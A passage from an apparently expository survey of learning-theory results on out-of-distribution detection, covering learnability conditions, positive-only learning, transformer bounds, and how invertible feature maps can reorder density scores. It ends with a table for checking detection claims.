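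Fang and colleagues prove positive results for two further settings. In the first, the known distribution is one of finitely many candidates. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each candidate, a single detector in the hypothesis space is close to optimal on the known data and on every unseen distribution paired with that candidate. They call this condition compatibility.

The other assumes that an equal mixture of known and unseen inputs covers the whole input space fairly evenly, with a density between 1/b and b. Detection is then learnable if some detector makes no errors and the hypothesis space is not too complex. The density assumption supplies the missing information because it implies that any region without known inputs contains unseen ones. It would fail for a new class confined to one small region, such as a single manufacturing defect.

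Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Unseen classes far from the known ones fit their assumption of a gap, under which the nearest-neighbour method is consistent. Unseen classes near the known ones may overlap with them, and Fang and colleagues call it an open question when such classes can be detected. The smooth densities of Garov and Chaudhuri are a partial answer.

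### Restricting the shape of the known region

Some theorems place the main assumption on the known classes, which a builder can at least inspect. If a detector only has to decide whether an input is known or unseen, its task is the same as learning from positive examples alone. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard result and its algorithm. The algorithm accepts an input only if every region compatible with the training examples contains it.

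If the known region is a rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides, the algorithm accepts the smallest such rectangle around the n training examples. This rectangle lies inside the true one, so the detector never accepts an input from an unseen class. A new example from a known class falls outside only if it is the new leftmost, rightmost, highest or lowest point, which happens with probability at most 4/(n + 1). With 79 training examples, the expected false-alarm rate is at most 5%. The only assumption about unseen classes is that they lie outside the true rectangle.

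The approach works exactly when the possible regions, together with all their finite intersections, have a finite VC dimension. Rectangles qualify because the intersection of two rectangles is another rectangle or empty, but half-planes do not because they can intersect to form polygons with any number of sides. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) note in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* that almost no interesting families are learnable from positive examples in the worst case.

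Lee and colleagues recover learnability by assuming that the builder can draw samples from a reference distribution. If the true distribution of all inputs is smooth relative to the reference distribution (roughly, no region is much more likely than under the reference), every family with a finite VC dimension becomes learnable. The algorithm uses the reference samples to estimate where unseen inputs might be. A new class in a region where the reference distribution has almost no probability would violate the smoothness assumption.

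Learning becomes harder if the algorithm must output a region from the original family, and Ben-David and colleagues show that some families then require a randomised algorithm. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, a follow-up by Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), finds a family for which the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor disprove that a deterministic algorithm exists. That result concerns very large infinite sets of inputs and has no bearing on digital images. The practical obstacle in all these papers is that known-class samples don't show where the unseen inputs lie.

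### The extension to transformers

*How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to transformers, the architecture used in language models and vision transformers. Its main theorem matches the earlier one. When known and unseen inputs never overlap, a transformer can learn detection if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

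They also state how large a network is enough. For two layers, the width in their theorem is (K + 1) · 2τ(2τd + 1), where K is the number of known classes, τ is now the number of tokens (the pieces the model divides its input into) and d is the number of values per token. A ViT-B/16 divides an image into 196 patches of 768 values each. With ten known classes, the formula gives a width of about 1.3 billion, compared with 768 in the actual network. A smaller network might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

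For smaller networks, Zhou and colleagues give a lower bound of the form (1 − e)^M on what they call the probability of learnability, where e is an approximation error that shrinks as the network grows. For the simpler of their two classifiers, M is (K + 1)^(n + 1), where K is the number of known classes and n is the number of possible inputs. With ten known classes and only 100 possible inputs, M is about 10^105, so the bound is close to zero unless e is below roughly 10^−105.

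The paper acknowledges that numerical experiments can hardly validate the theory, because real data is complex and training tends to end in local optima. It uses the theory to motivate GROD, a method that generates artificial outliers and penalises the network for accepting them. GROD may well improve detection, but its results depend on how closely real unseen classes resemble the artificial outliers, and the theorem does not guarantee a close resemblance.

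### Why keeping all the information is not enough

An invertible feature map lets one recover the input from its features. It leaves total variation distance unchanged, so the best possible detection from the features is as good as from the raw inputs. But *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that an invertible map can still make a detector rank inputs in the wrong order.

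Their argument concerns detectors that flag inputs where the density of the known data is low. Under an invertible, differentiable map f, the density changes according to

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x. The determinant measures how much f expands volume near x. Where f spreads points out, the density falls, and where it squeezes them together, the density rises.

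For example, suppose 90% of known inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 10% evenly between 1 and 2. The density is 0.9 in the first interval and 0.1 in the second, so a density detector rates inputs in the second interval as more unusual. Now suppose f stretches the first interval by a factor of 18 and leaves the length of the second unchanged. The densities become 0.05 and 0.1, so the detector rates the common inputs as more unusual than the rare ones. This reversal happens even though the densities are exact and f loses no information. The map also satisfies the bi-Lipschitz condition with L₁ = 1 and L₂ = 18, so it doesn't shrink any distance.

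Le Lan and Dinh prove that an invertible map can change the density of the known data almost without limit. If that density, p(x), is positive on a convex set, then for any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible map that gives each input a new density equal to its score. The map only has to stretch one coordinate by p(x)/s(x). Another invertible map makes the density the same everywhere, so it no longer ranks inputs.

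Fixing the distribution of the features doesn't remove the problem. Suppose f is trained so that the known features follow a standard Gaussian, and vectors far from the centre are flagged. In two or more dimensions, an invertible map can rotate a small region so that any two chosen points trade places and exchange densities, while the overall distribution stays exactly the same. A typical known input and an outlier can therefore swap positions.

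Distance scores also depend on the representation. Mahalanobis distance is unaffected by an invertible linear map, so it could undo the division by 30, but a nonlinear map can change its ranking. But with unlimited data and capacity, a probe trained on examples of both classes can learn the right boundary in any invertible representation.

Le Lan and Dinh propose as a principle that, with unlimited data and capacity, an anomaly detector should give the same answer in every invertible representation. One can reject this principle, since people train feature maps to make distances meaningful. But the detection claim then depends on the choice of representation, and the builder has to justify that choice for the unseen classes in question.

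A density ratio meets the principle because it divides the density of the known data by that of a background distribution, so the change of volume cancels. In the example, if the background is spread evenly from 0 to 2, with density 0.5, the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2 both before and after the stretch. The background distribution is an explicit guess at how unseen inputs are distributed, much like the reference distribution of Lee and colleagues. The ratio will be misleading if that guess is wrong.

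### A table for judging claims

A claim about detection may rest on a theorem, a test or a property of the training method. The reader can look for the assumption that connects the theorem, test or property to the unseen class and ask whether it still holds after applying f.

| Claim | Assumption that carries it | How to check it | What would break it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "It catches 95% of unseen inputs at 5% false alarms." | The features of every class covered are at least 0.9 from the known ones in total variation, and the score uses the difference | Ask for detection rates for each held-out class, including near ones | A new class that f places among the known ones |
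| "At most 5% of known inputs cause an alarm." | Calibration examples are fresh and exchangeable with future known inputs | Look for reused training data, near-duplicates and changes over time | Drift in the known classes; the claim also says nothing about detection |
| "It detects at least 90% of unseen inputs, with 95% confidence." | Future unseen inputs follow the same distribution as those in the collected mixture | Ask where the mixture came from, and have experts label a sample of it | A class absent from the mixture, or an estimate of the unseen share that is too low |
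| "It misses at most 14% of new classes." | Held-out and future classes come from the same population | Ask who chose the held-out classes, and whether anyone retrained the network or changed its settings afterwards | Future classes closer to the known ones than the held-out classes were |
| "The feature map preserves distances." | The lower constant is large enough to matter, and input distance reflects the difference between classes | Ask for both constants and the inputs that they cover | A spectral limit above 1, downsampling, or classes that differ little in pixels |
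| "It will flag every input near this one." | L is a valid upper bound for f and the score together | Derive L from the weights, and compare the radius with one brightness level | An L estimated from sampled pairs |
| "The features keep all the information." | Distance or density in feature space ranks unseen inputs as unusual | Test the actual score on held-out classes, not just a probe | An invertible map that reorders densities |
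| "Theory shows that detection is learnable." | A gap, a smooth density, a known shape or a reference distribution, with constants known in advance | Restate the assumption for feature vectors, and compare the required sample and network sizes with the real ones | Feature collapse, which can close the gap |
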